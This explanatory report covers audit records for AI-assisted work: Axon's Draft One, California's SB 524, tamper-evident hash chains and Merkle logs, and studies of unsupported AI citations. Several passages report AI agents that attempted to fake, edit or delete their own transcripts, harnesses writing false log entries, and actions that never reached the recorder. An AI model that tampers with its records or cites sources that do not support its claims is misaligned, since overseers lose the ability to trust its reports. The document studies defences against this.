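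AuditWeave has six types of event. A source is a document or dataset. A retrieval selects material from sources, and a transformation processes data. An inference is a model producing an output, and a decision is a conclusion. The last type, which Nakrani calls an attestation, is a person's sign-off. Every event includes the name of the actor responsible and links to the earlier events it depends on.

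For the bank, the ledger extract and the credit policy would be sources. The query that adds up overdue loans is a transformation linked to the ledger extract, and the search that found the definition is a retrieval linked to the policy. The model's draft is an inference linked to the query and the search. The published sentence is a decision linked to the draft, and the sign-off is linked to the sentence. An inspector who starts from the sentence and follows the links backwards reaches the ledger extract in three steps.

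None of the library's six event types is made for recording that a person replaced one wording with another, though the bank could record the analyst's edit as a decision with a human actor. This gap matters for written reports, where much of a dispute may be about who wrote what. The links also show only which material went into a step, not whether it supports the resulting sentence.

In Nakrani's first measurements, recording an event took about 22 microseconds, 93 times as long as the 0.24 microseconds needed to add a plain entry to a list. A single call to a model typically takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds, so nobody would notice the delay. Checking a record of 100,000 events took 1.2 seconds, and tracing a conclusion through all of them took about a tenth of a second.

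He then altered records in 2,000 trials, 500 each for editing an event, swapping two events, deleting one and inserting a forged one. The library detected every alteration. As Nakrani says, detection follows from the design, so the trials only confirm that the code works as intended.

All of these tests concern the software. None had auditors trace a disputed conclusion with and without the tool, which would be the more interesting experiment. The design also depends on the software recording events accurately. If a programmer's mistake links the draft to last quarter's ledger extract, the record will pass every integrity check but send the inspector to the wrong file.

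### A police report without a first draft

Axon's Draft One is the best-documented case of a widely sold product that left out a field. It uses a variant of ChatGPT to turn the audio, but not the video, from an officer's body camera into the narrative part of a police report. The draft has bracketed placeholders where the recording lacks information. The officer edits the text, types his name under a statement that he has reviewed it, and pastes the text into the police force's records system.

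In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, published an investigation based on Axon's manuals and public records from police agencies. It found that Draft One saved neither the first draft nor any later version. Once the officer closed the window, the draft was gone, and only the officer could say, from memory, which words were the model's.

EFF gives the example of a police report that says a man made a threatening gesture. The officer may have seen the gesture, or the model may have inferred it from the audio. EFF also notes that people say "yeah" to signal that they are listening, which a model might turn into agreement or even a confession. If the report is false, the officer faces severe penalties for lying but probably milder ones for overlooking a software error. Without the model's draft, nobody can tell which the officer did.

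Draft One's logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft, signed the statement or changed a setting, but in 2025 it was hard to count the reports written with it. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because it required a disclosure sentence in each report and could search for "draft one". Axon itself tracked which reports used the product, and exported the list for one Colorado department that asked for help.

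### Axon's reasons and EFF's reply

Axon was open about the missing drafts, at least with its customers. At a recorded panel discussion, a product manager said the company didn't store the original draft "and that's by design", because it didn't want to create "more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. A court may order a police agency to hand over anything it stores. A colleague added that officers using a word processor had never had to save every version of a report as they rewrote it.

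EFF replied that the comparison fails because a report typed in a word processor comes from one person's thinking, while a Draft One report involves two parties, Axon and the officer. EFF would treat the text that Axon sent and the officer's version of it as two separate records. It also asked why an agency wouldn't want evidence of how accurate a new product was.

EFF thinks police should not use AI for reports at all, so it is not neutral, and the word-processor argument has some merit. The officer signs the final text and is responsible for every word, whoever drafted it. The recording usually survives too, so a lawyer can compare the report with it. But a lawyer cross-examining the officer about a doubtful sentence will naturally ask where it came from. If the officer typed the report, the sentence must be the officer's own, but if Draft One was used, even an honest officer may no longer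 know whether the software wrote it.

Axon's use of the drafts also suggests they are valuable. In an *FAQ* (2025) dated two weeks before EFF's investigation, Axon described a programme that compares AI drafts with submitted reports at participating agencies to learn what officers correct. The company keeps summaries of the edits for up to seven years, with personal details removed. These summaries help Axon improve the product but are of little use to a defendant. For a second programme, which learns each agency's house style, Axon promises in its *Detailed Description of Use Case Draft One Customized Rules* to delete the pairs of drafts and reports within six hours.

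### What California now requires

California's governor signed SB 524 on 10 October 2025, according to the Kiowa County Press article *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate emerging practice*. Utah was the only state that already required police to disclose AI use in reports. California's law requires disclosure and also regulates the records.

California's *Penal Code section 13663* now requires a police report written fully or partly with AI to say so and to name the program. The officer must sign to confirm that he reviewed the report and that the facts are true. The agency must keep the first draft and an audit trail for as long as it keeps the official report. The audit trail must identify at least the person who used the AI and any video or audio footage that went into the report.

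The duty to keep drafts in Section 13663 covers only the first draft, which the section defines as the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence". Some summaries describe a stricter law that never took effect. A law firm's note, LCW's *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI Assisted Police Reports*, says that agencies must keep all drafts and that the audit trail must identify who made edits. Section 13663 requires neither, though the version before the California Legislature (2025) in April would have required agencies to keep all drafts. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes the requirement correctly to its deputies.

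The section also addresses part of Axon's worry about disclosure by counting only the signed report, not the draft, as the officer's statement. If the model transcribed something wrongly and the officer corrected it, a lawyer should find it harder to present the draft's version as the officer's first account.

### What Draft One keeps now

Axon responded by adding a setting that retains original drafts. Its release notes for November and December list the setting as a new feature for state and local police in the United States, available there from 11 December (Axon, 2025). Little seems to have changed since. The only Draft One item announced for January and February was an option to give feedback by video call (Axon, 2026). The July notes have no section on Draft One, but they introduce a single page where administrators can search all audit events (Axon, 2026). This page makes entries easier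 to find but does not add to what is recorded about each run.

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised on 18 May, explains the setting in detail, although it still describes the feature as forthcoming. Axon leaves retention off by default so that drafts don't pile up before an agency has updated its own policies. When retention is on, the software stores the draft as it stood before the officer inserted it into the report and began editing, but none of the edited versions.

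One deletion option removes each draft along with the recordings it came from. California requires agencies to keep the draft as long as the report, so an agency that deletes recordings before reports would break the law by choosing this option, and Axon advises such agencies against it. In Axon's own records system, redacting the narrative while partly sealing a case also deletes the entire original draft, unless the agency has already downloaded a copy.

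The logs contain more than they used to, or at least more than EFF described. They include the officer's name and network address, the recordings used, the incident type, the level of the charge and whether there was an arrest. By default, Draft One blocks reports on felonies and arrests, though agencies can allow both. If an officer changes the incident type to get around a block, the log will show it. Administrators can now also run a report on all use across the agency, which would have prevented Lafayette's problem.

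### What a defence lawyer still could not answer

Suppose a lawyer in California defends a man accused of stealing a phone. The police report contains the sentence "He admitted taking the phone." The agency has turned on draft retention and complied with section 13663, and the lawyer obtains everything the agency kept.

| The lawyer's question | What the kept material offers |
|---|---|
| Did AI write part of the report? | Yes, from the notice and the log |
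| Which recordings did it use? | Their identification numbers are in the log |
| Was the sentence in the AI's draft? | The retained draft settles this |
| Did the officer give the AI notes before it wrote the draft? | The log records that he did, but not what they contained |
| Who made each later change, and in what order? | Draft One saves no edited versions |
| Did he generate several drafts and pick one? | The log lists each request, but the guide doesn't make clear which texts survive |
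| Which model version and settings produced the draft? | Neither is among the log entries that the guide describes |

The officer's notes are the most serious gap. Before drafting, Draft One prompts the officer to type or speak extra details, which it works into the draft. Axon doesn't store these notes. In Axon's records system, Draft One also uses whatever the officer has already entered in the report's other fields, and the guide doesn't mention keeping a copy of those fields as they were when the draft was made.

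If the retained draft doesn't contain the sentence about the phone, a person added it later. If it does, and the log shows that the officer supplied no notes, the model most likely took the sentence from the recording or a field in the report. The lawyer can play the recording and may find that her client only said "yeah" while the officer was talking.

If the sentence is in the draft and the officer did supply notes, she can't tell whether he typed that the man confessed before the camera was running, which would be his own testimony, or the model misread the "yeah". The recording doesn't help, because it contains no clear confession in either case. The retained draft may even mislead her, because Axon marks it as AI-generated although some of its content may be the officer's own account.

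Agencies can also let officers generate a draft without a recording. The officer speaks or types an account, the model turns it into a report, and the software discards the original account. Section 13663 requires only the footage used, if any, and the first draft, so an agency could comply fully and still lose the only input.

The missing model version is a smaller gap, but it would matter if Axon ever discovered that one version tended to report confessions that nobody made. The company's *Draft One Product Card* tells buyers that "Creativity is turned off" and concludes that every draft reflects only the evidence and the officer's narration. This presumably refers to the randomness setting, but the most likely words can still be false when randomness is turned down. The lawyer also couldn't confirm from the listed log entries that the setting was off when the model wrote this draft.

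Outside California she may have much less. If an agency has left retention off, she has only a log entry, a signed report and the officer's recollection.

Most of this would be technically easy to fix, since the notes are a few sentences of text and the version and settings fit on a single line. But keeping the notes would change how officers write them. Axon's guide currently encourages officers to treat them as an informal memo "for your eyes only", and officers would then have to write for the defence lawyer as well.

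## Showing that the record has not been altered

The organisation that keeps a run record may also gain from changing it. Suppose the bank's ledger query correctly returned 76 million in overdue loans, but the model got the figure wrong and the bank published 3.6% instead of 3.8%. The head of credit risk approved the report even though the record held the correct figure. A year later, an inspector announces a visit. If someone then changes the saved query result from 76 to 72 million, the record matches the report and the error seems to come from the ledger.

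In an ordinary database, an administrator can alter a stored record with one command. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) surveyed the documentation of eleven tools that companies use to record what their AI systems do. As of June 2026, none offered a cryptographic way to detect later changes to a record.

Careful reading is an unreliable way to detect alterations. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) tested it on 115 records of AI agents, systems in which a model carries out a task through a series of tool calls. The researchers changed one thing in a copy of each record and asked readers whether the record they were shown had been altered. Three people read each one, and a majority flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals. Of the three models tested, the one best at telling them apart flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. The researchers had refined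 the alterations until a strong model couldn't tell copy from original side by side, so readers may do better with cruder alterations.

### A hash, then a chain

SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte code, called a hash, whether the file holds one word or a thousand pages. The same file always produces the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with that hash. An auditor who has the original hash can therefore check whether the record has been altered by hashing the file she receives and comparing the two.

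A hash depends on the record's exact bytes rather than its meaning. Changing 76 to 72 produces a completely different code, but so does adding a space or saving the same fields in another order. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) therefore treats choosing one fixed format before hashing as a security matter. Without a fixed format, a mismatch could come from a forgery or from a software update.

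A hash stored next to its file does little good, because whoever edits the file can replace the hash too. A hash chain links the entries, so that each one contains the hash of the one before. If cᵢ is the content of entry i, its hash is

> hᵢ = H(cᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so its hash covers only its own content. Here is a four-entry log for the bank's report, with invented four-character codes in place of real hashes:

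| Entry | Original hash | After editing entry 2 | After also recomputing the later hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The analyst's request | a41c | a41c | a41c |
| 2. Query result, 76 million overdue | 7be0 | 05fa | 05fa |
| 3. The model's draft | 19d3 | 19d3 | e6b7 |
| 4. The approval | c852 | c852 | 30c9 |

If someone only changes 76 to 72, the hash of entry 2 becomes 05fa, but entry 3 still contains 7be0. Anyone who checks the chain will find the mismatch there. A more thorough forger puts 05fa into entry 3, recomputes its hash, and does the same for entry 4. The chain is then consistent again, and only someone who knows that the last hash used to be c852 can expose the change.

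Adding a secret key to the calculation stops outsiders from recomputing the chain. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) describes such a log and reports that its software detected all 500 attempts at tampering, but the attacker in these tests didn't have the key, as the bank would. Digital signatures have the same weakness, because a bank can sign a rewritten log as easily as the original. *Auditable Agents* (2026) ranks signed records above hash-chained, append-only and unprotected ones for integrity, because outsiders can verify them without relying on the original system. That ranking makes sense when the threat is an intruder rather than the bank itself.

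To detect a change made by the bank itself, someone outside its control has to hold the hash c852. A signature helps here because the bank can't easily deny issuing a hash it signed.

### Proving one entry out of a million

To tie entry 2 to the last hash in a chain, the inspector needs every later entry as well. With a million entries this is slow, and it may show her a great deal that she has no reason to see. A Merkle tree avoids the problem by hashing the entries in pairs, then the pairs in pairs, until one hash remains, called the root. With a, b, c and d as the hashes of the four entries:

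> left = H(a ‖ b)  
> right = H(c ‖ d)  
> root = H(left ‖ right)

Editing entry 2 changes b, and therefore "left" and the root. The other half of the tree stays the same. To prove that entry 2 belongs to the log, the bank gives the inspector entry 2 along with a and "right". The inspector computes b, then "left", then the root, and compares the result with the root that an outside party holds.

A proof for a log of four entries needs two extra hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more, so a log of N entries needs about log₂(N). For a million entries, that is about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) measured 14 hashes and 448 bytes for a log of 10,000 entries. In another test, Zhang changed the third of five entries directly in the database, and the proof against the original root failed.

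A Merkle tree can also show that a log has changed only by having entries added at the end. Suppose the regulator holds the root of the first four entries and the log now has seven. The old root is the left branch of the new tree, so the regulator needs only the hash of the right branch to compute the new root. If the result matches the log's current root, the first four entries are unchanged. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), a standard for public logs of website certificates, gives the general procedure, which needs at most ⌈log₂(N)⌉ + 1 hashes for a log that now has N entries. The standard also adds one marker byte to entries and a different one to pairs of hashes before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off an inner part of the tree as an entry.

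As Zhang acknowledges, an owner with full access to the machine can still get around all of this by stopping the software, editing the storage and rebuilding the tree. The defence is again to store the roots elsewhere.

### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, put these pieces together and measured what they cost. Their recorder writes an event for each action an agent takes, with eight fields:

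- the action that the model proposed
- the automatic rules that checked it, and their verdicts
- any human approval, with the approver's identity and the text shown to them
- the command that actually ran
- what changed as a result
- the documents and earlier outputs it drew on, and whether it ran in a test or live system
- the versions of the software involved
- which other agent requested it, if any

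Recording the proposed action separately from the executed command lets an investigator see whether a person approved one thing and the system did another. The recorder leaves out reasoning traces, partly because they vary between vendors and versions.

The software links the events in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree over each batch, usually of 100 events. It then combines the tree's root, M, with the result for the previous batch:

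> Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

Only Rₜ and a pointer to its predecessor go on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain jointly. If the operator deletes a whole batch, the next one points to a missing batch.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. They edited events, deleted them, swapped their order, and created forks, in which two versions of the log share a beginning and then diverge. The table shows the share of attempts their software detected as they added each layer of protection.

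| Attack | No hashes | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Roots on a blockchain as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone missed changes to the last event, because no later event contains its hash. The tree detected these changes. Forks matter most when the party under suspicion keeps the log, because that party could alter an event and recompute all the later hashes, which creates a fork. Only the roots on the blockchain exposed this.

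With every layer switched on, the recorder used a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. The paper presents these figures as added overhead, but a plain log used 20 microseconds and 272 bytes in the same test, so the real increase is smaller. Preparing a blockchain transaction at the end of each batch took about 30 milliseconds.

Lodging the roots for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a low-fee network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues call these figures illustrative because they measured the computing work in 100 transactions on a test network and converted it at assumed prices. Larger batches cost less but give a forger more time to alter recent events before the root is lodged. At one event per second, a batch of 1,000 takes about 17 minutes to fill.

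The evidence for how this would work in practice is thin. A program generated most of the events, and only 38 came from real runs of a coding agent. The researchers made the forgeries themselves, so, as in Nakrani's trials, the perfect scores mainly show that the code works as intended. The researchers also planted failures and did not time real investigators at work. One search does show a practical benefit of separate fields. A text search for a particular safety check returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search by field returned only the correct one.

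### Opening some entries and keeping others closed

An inspector with a question about one sentence shouldn't have to read about every customer in the log. In the Flight Recorder, the hashes cover short event records, which give the time, the tool and the hash of the content. The software can encrypt the content and store it separately. It derives a key for each batch from one master secret, and a key for each event from the batch key:

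> Kₜ = HKDF(master secret, batch t)  
> kₜ,ᵢ = HKDF(Kₜ, event i)

HKDF is a standard one-way function for deriving keys. The bank gives the inspector the key for entry 2. She decrypts the content, hashes it, compares the result with the hash in the event record, and follows the Merkle proof up to the lodged root. Her key can't decrypt any other entry. If she also has the batch's event records, she can see that other entries exist and ask for them, which makes it harder for the bank to show her only the flattering ones.

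This works as long as the bank hands out keys one at a time. Someone who obtains the batch key, for example through a subpoena, can read every event in that batch. Destroying a single event's key doesn't make its content unreadable, because the bank can derive the key again. This complicates deletion duties under privacy law.

NovaFabric instead removes passwords and similar secrets from the record before anyone shares it, and adds a signed statement that it did so. After Seyedkazemi Ardebili repaired its rules, the system removed all 14 types of planted credential and left nine harmless decoys in place.

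### Where to lodge the root

The choice of place determines whom the inspector has to trust.

| Place | What she relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Whoever runs the storage | The bank may run it |
| Timestamping service | The service's clock and signing key | Other versions may have timestamps too |
| Public transparency log | The log's operator | It can show different people different contents |
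| Blockchain | The network staying in operation | It needs more machinery than most disputes do |

Write-once storage does not allow saved data to be overwritten or deleted, usually for a set period. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider it sufficient for internal audits when combined with a hash chain. It is less useful to an outside inspector because, as Brömme points out, a log that the operator runs still requires trust in the operator.

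*Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) sets out a protocol in which the bank sends a timestamping service only a hash of its record. The service adds the time, signs both and returns them. It must not examine the hash beyond checking its type and length, and must not name the requester in the result. The bank can then prove that its record existed before that time without revealing anything about its loans.

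But the bank could obtain timestamps for two versions on the same evening, one with 76 million and one with 72 million, and later produce whichever suits it. Neither timestamp refers to the other. To rule this out, the bank has to give its root to someone else that day, or publish it where outsiders can see every root the bank has published.

A public transparency log is meant for that kind of publication. Website owners use such logs to look for certificates issued for their sites without permission. But Laurie and colleagues warn that a misbehaving log can show different contents to different users, so each log counts as a trusted third party. *Notarized Agents* (2026) adds that a log's operator can leave matching entries out of a search result without the searcher noticing. To guard against this, the searcher can download the whole log and search it herself, or require that entries go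 to several independent logs and query them all.

### The case for and against a blockchain

If one firm's agent passes a task to another firm's agent and the result causes harm, each firm will have its own log, but the two may not have agreed on a neutral third party. In that case, Bindschaedler and colleagues argue, a blockchain is the only option that requires no earlier agreement on whom to trust with the roots. Anyone with a log entry and its proof can check the entry, even if the firm that recorded it has since collapsed. If a recorder posts two different roots for the same batch, both are visible, and the earlier one counts while the later one is evidence of misconduct.

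Cost is hardly an objection, since a bank that lodged one root every night would pay less than a dollar a year at the fees the paper assumes for the low-fee network.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested no alternatives, so the claim that only a blockchain can do this rests on a theoretical comparison. The two sides also still need some agreement. The other side has to know which blockchain address belongs to the recorder, and someone has to store the entries and proofs where both sides can get them. Many low-fee networks depend on a single operator to order transactions, so an outage can delay lodging. A firm can also delay it deliberately unless somebody watches. Brömme notes that the order of roots on a blockchain may reflect fees and network delays instead of the order of events.

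Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves say that a transparency log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have already agreed on an auditor. Most official documents fit that description, since banks have supervisors and police reports go to courts. A bank could email 32 bytes to its supervisor every evening. NovaFabric also works without a blockchain, by combining a signature, a timestamp and a Merkle log. Its checks caught all three kinds of tampering in its author's tests, but no independent party has tried them yet. A blockchain therefore seems worth the trouble mainly for disputes between organisations that have no authority in common.

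### False from the start

A programmer's mistake or a deliberate lie can put a false entry into a record that passes every integrity check. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that whoever holds NovaFabric's signing key can sign a false record that no later check will detect.

Dai and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a harness, the software that passes messages between a model and its tools and usually writes the record. They gave one harness a hash chain over its record and then made it write false entries. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model did not generate. The chain verified in all 28 runs.

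The agents may also interfere with the evidence. Brömme cites an independent investigation of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators found attempts to fake, edit or delete parts of the transcripts. Roots stored outside the agents' reach would expose later edits, but not entries that were already false when the recorder hashed them.

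### Events that never reached the recorder

An action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry to protect. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their goals. Because their batches are linked, an auditor can detect a missing batch, but not an event that the recorder never received.

Such gaps can occur without bad faith. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, rejects a reply in which the model requests several tool calls at once. In 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model, the harness rejected replies for this or one other reason and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection, leaving records that looked complete.

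Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that stronger seals can't reveal actions missing from the log. Suppose a firm claims that a person approved everything its agent did. That claim could be true, or the agent could also have done something without approval and never logged it. The log, signatures, hash chain and lodged roots would be the same in both cases, so no check that uses only these can confirm the claim. In Zhao's constructed example, a signed and chained log contains three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway delivered four.

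The gateway's log helps because the agent doesn't write it. Dai and colleagues tested the same idea with a ledger kept outside the harness that copied every message to and from the model and logged every process and changed file. Comparing the ledger with the harness's own record, using rules fixed in advance, exposed 64 of 66 alterations and produced no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the method might work less well on longer or messier tasks. None of the sixteen agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

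Whoever runs the outside ledger could falsify it too. As a check, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model vendor's own copies of all 708 model calls in these tests, and every one matched. A bank could use its vendor's copies in the same way, or the query log of its loan database if another department runs the database. The log would be less independent, since both departments answer to the same management.

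### Lost or withheld content

If the bank loses the content of entry 2, the lodged root still proves that a log existed that evening, but it can't show whether the query returned 76 or 72 million. The inspector is in the same position if the bank has the entry but claims to have lost it.

Zhao would call such a case undecidable and report the lost record as a separate failure, because a missing entry doesn't prove that anyone broke a rule. This treats honest firms fairly, but it also gives dishonest firms a reason to lose embarrassing entries. The American audit rule on gaps in working papers reduces that incentive by requiring the firm to produce other persuasive evidence. Hashes make such a rule easier to enforce. If the short event record for entry 2 survives, with its time and its proof, the bank can't claim that the entry never existed. The bank could also deposit an encrypted copy of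 the content with an outside party each evening. Someone other than the bank would also need to hold the keys, because a copy that only the bank can open is as easy to withhold as the original.

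## Linking each claim to its source

A complete, unaltered run record can hold hundreds of pages without showing which of them a particular sentence depends on. An inspector who doubts the sentence then has to search them all. A citation is supposed to save her this work by pointing to the material behind the sentence. How much she can rely on the citation depends partly on how the system attached it.

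### Three ways to attach a citation

Many research products have the model cite as it writes. The software numbers the retrieved documents, and the model generates a document's number after a sentence just as it generates the words. Software can check that the number matches a supplied document, but that document may be unrelated to the sentence.

Other systems write the text first, then add citations by searching for documents that agree with each sentence. The documents are normally real, but the claim can't have come from them. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, therefore describe such citations as unfaithful to the model by design. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means writing from retrieved documents.) A search for agreement can also miss conflicting evidence. If nine documents give a figure as 3.4% and one gives it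 as 3.8%, a search for support for 3.8% may return only the one.

A third method returns exact passages from documents the user supplies. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) mentions an Anthropic service of this kind that gives the position of each cited passage down to the character. If software uses those positions to copy the passage from the document, the model can't invent the quotation. But the model still chooses the passage and writes the sentence that cites it, and it may get the passage's meaning wrong.

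### Four tests of a citation

None of these methods guarantees that the source supports the claim, so someone has to check the citation. There are four things to check, and some take much more work than others.

| Test | Question | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Is there such a source? | Look it up, or request the web address |
| Topic | Is it about the same subject? | Skim it |
| Support | Can a reader conclude from it that the claim is true? | Read the relevant passage closely |
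| Use | Did the model rely on it? | Compare runs with and without the source, or examine the model's internal workings |

A source that is on the same topic as a claim is only weak evidence that the source supports it. Retrieval software picks documents that resemble the question, so most of what it returns will be on topic whether or not it supports the claim.

Whether a source supports a claim is also separate from whether the model used that source. A model may draw on a document and misstate it, or answer from its weights and cite a document that happens to agree.

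### A corrected brief that was still wrong

The Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd* shows how a cited source can exist without supporting the claim attached to it. In January 2026 the plaintiffs' lawyer filed a brief prepared with a generative AI tool. Five days later the other side pointed out invented quotations, false citations and legal principles that the cited cases did not contain. The lawyer filed a corrected brief the next day. In her order of 1 July, the judge found that the correction deleted the quotation marks around false statements of law but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases (Will, 2026, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*).

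Her example is *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a real Delaware decision from 2002. The corrected brief cited it for the principle that people who manage a company on others' behalf almost always have personal financial stakes aligned with the company's. Will found no such principle in the decision, which concerns the use of company funds for personal benefit. Someone who looked up the case would find it and see that it deals with company money and personal interests, but would have to read it to notice that it doesn't support the brief.

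Deleting the quotation marks also made the errors harder to catch. A checker can search a decision for a quoted sentence and see within seconds that it isn't there. With a paraphrase, a failed search doesn't show that the claim is wrong, so the checker has to read the decision.

The lawyer at first insisted that the cases were real and supported his arguments. According to Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026), the court held on 13 November that deleting the quotation marks did not fix the errors, because a lawyer who learns of such errors has a duty to review the cases and correct what the brief claims about them. The court fined him $2,500, an amount also given in *Richards Layton Atty Fined For AI Gaffe, Firm Not Sanctioned* (Krebs, 2026). It did not sanction his firm, which had a policy requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output.

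California's courts set a similar standard for lawyers, which amounts to the support test. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) quotes a July appeal decision repeating that lawyers must read the authorities they cite to determine that these "stand for the propositions for which they are cited".

### Web addresses that never existed

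Checking that a cited source exists is the easiest test to automate, yet research systems still cite sources that don't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the web addresses that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic cited in answers to 100 research questions. Two of the systems were deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report.

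When an address didn't work, the researchers looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. A copy showed that the page had once existed, and if there was none, they assumed the model had invented the address. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the addresses didn't work, and 3% to 13% had apparently never existed.

The two deep research agents failed in different ways. Of the addresses cited by Google's agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 13.3% appeared to be invented. For OpenAI's agent the share was 3.5%, but another 6.6% had once led to real pages that had since gone offline. An invented address should make an auditor doubt the system that produced it, while a page that went offline may have been a good source, and the fault is that nobody saved a copy.

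The archive test counts a real page as invented if the page is offline and the Wayback Machine never captured it. Rao and colleagues call their estimates lower bounds, but this error makes them too high.

The same team wrote a small program, urlhealth, that tests addresses in this way, and let three models use it to correct their citations on 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of addresses, often because a site blocked it or required payment. In an earlier trial, the smaller GPT-5 nano used the program but kept proposing addresses the program had flagged.

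This improvement is easy and probably worth making everywhere, but it only addresses whether the cited page exists. A model that replaces a dead link with a live one has added a citation after writing the sentence, and the new page may support the claim no better than the old one.

### Working links and unsupported claims

*Cited but Not Verified* measured in one study whether cited sources exist, whether they are on topic, and whether they support the claims attached to them. Onweller and colleagues at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers tested 14 models on 130 research queries from two public collections. Each model searched the web and wrote a report with links. A program that used no AI then split each report into sentences and matched them with the links, and other software fetched the linked pages.

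A link passed the first test if the page loaded. An AI judge then checked whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's facts, numbers and dates. A sentence failed the support test if the page contradicted it, didn't mention the point or left it uncertain.

| Model | Queries that produced a cited report | Links that worked | On topic | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
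| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
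| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

The open models Pixtral, Llama and OSS-120B, which anyone can download, often failed to produce a cited report at all. For the other eleven models, which the paper calls frontier models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Only one of GPT-5.4's 2,159 links failed, yet more than half of its claims lacked support. A reviewer who clicked on a few links and saw relevant pages would greatly overestimate how well the sources supported the claims.

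Newer versions were not reliably better. Support rose from 52% to 59% between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, but fell from 77% to 54% between Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and from 59% to 48% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. An organisation that upgrades its model therefore has to measure citation support again.

### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls that two of the models could make while researching a report. This table gives the share of claims that the cited page supported:

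| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The share of links that worked and the share of pages that were on topic both stayed above 92% throughout. The paper reports an average fall in support of 42%, by which it means percentage points, averaged from 62 for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Opus 4.6. Relative to its starting level, support fell 79% for GPT-5.4 and 28% for Opus 4.6.

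The paper attributes the fall to information overload, in which a model is more likely to mix pages up when it has more of them to combine. That's plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other causes. A report based on 150 calls may contain more specific claims than one based on two, and specific claims are harder to support. GPT-5.4 also declined unevenly, dropping 33 points between two and ten calls but only 9 between ten and a hundred.

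### How far to trust these figures

The support scores come from an AI judge. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand and adjusted it, but they don't report how often it agreed with people.

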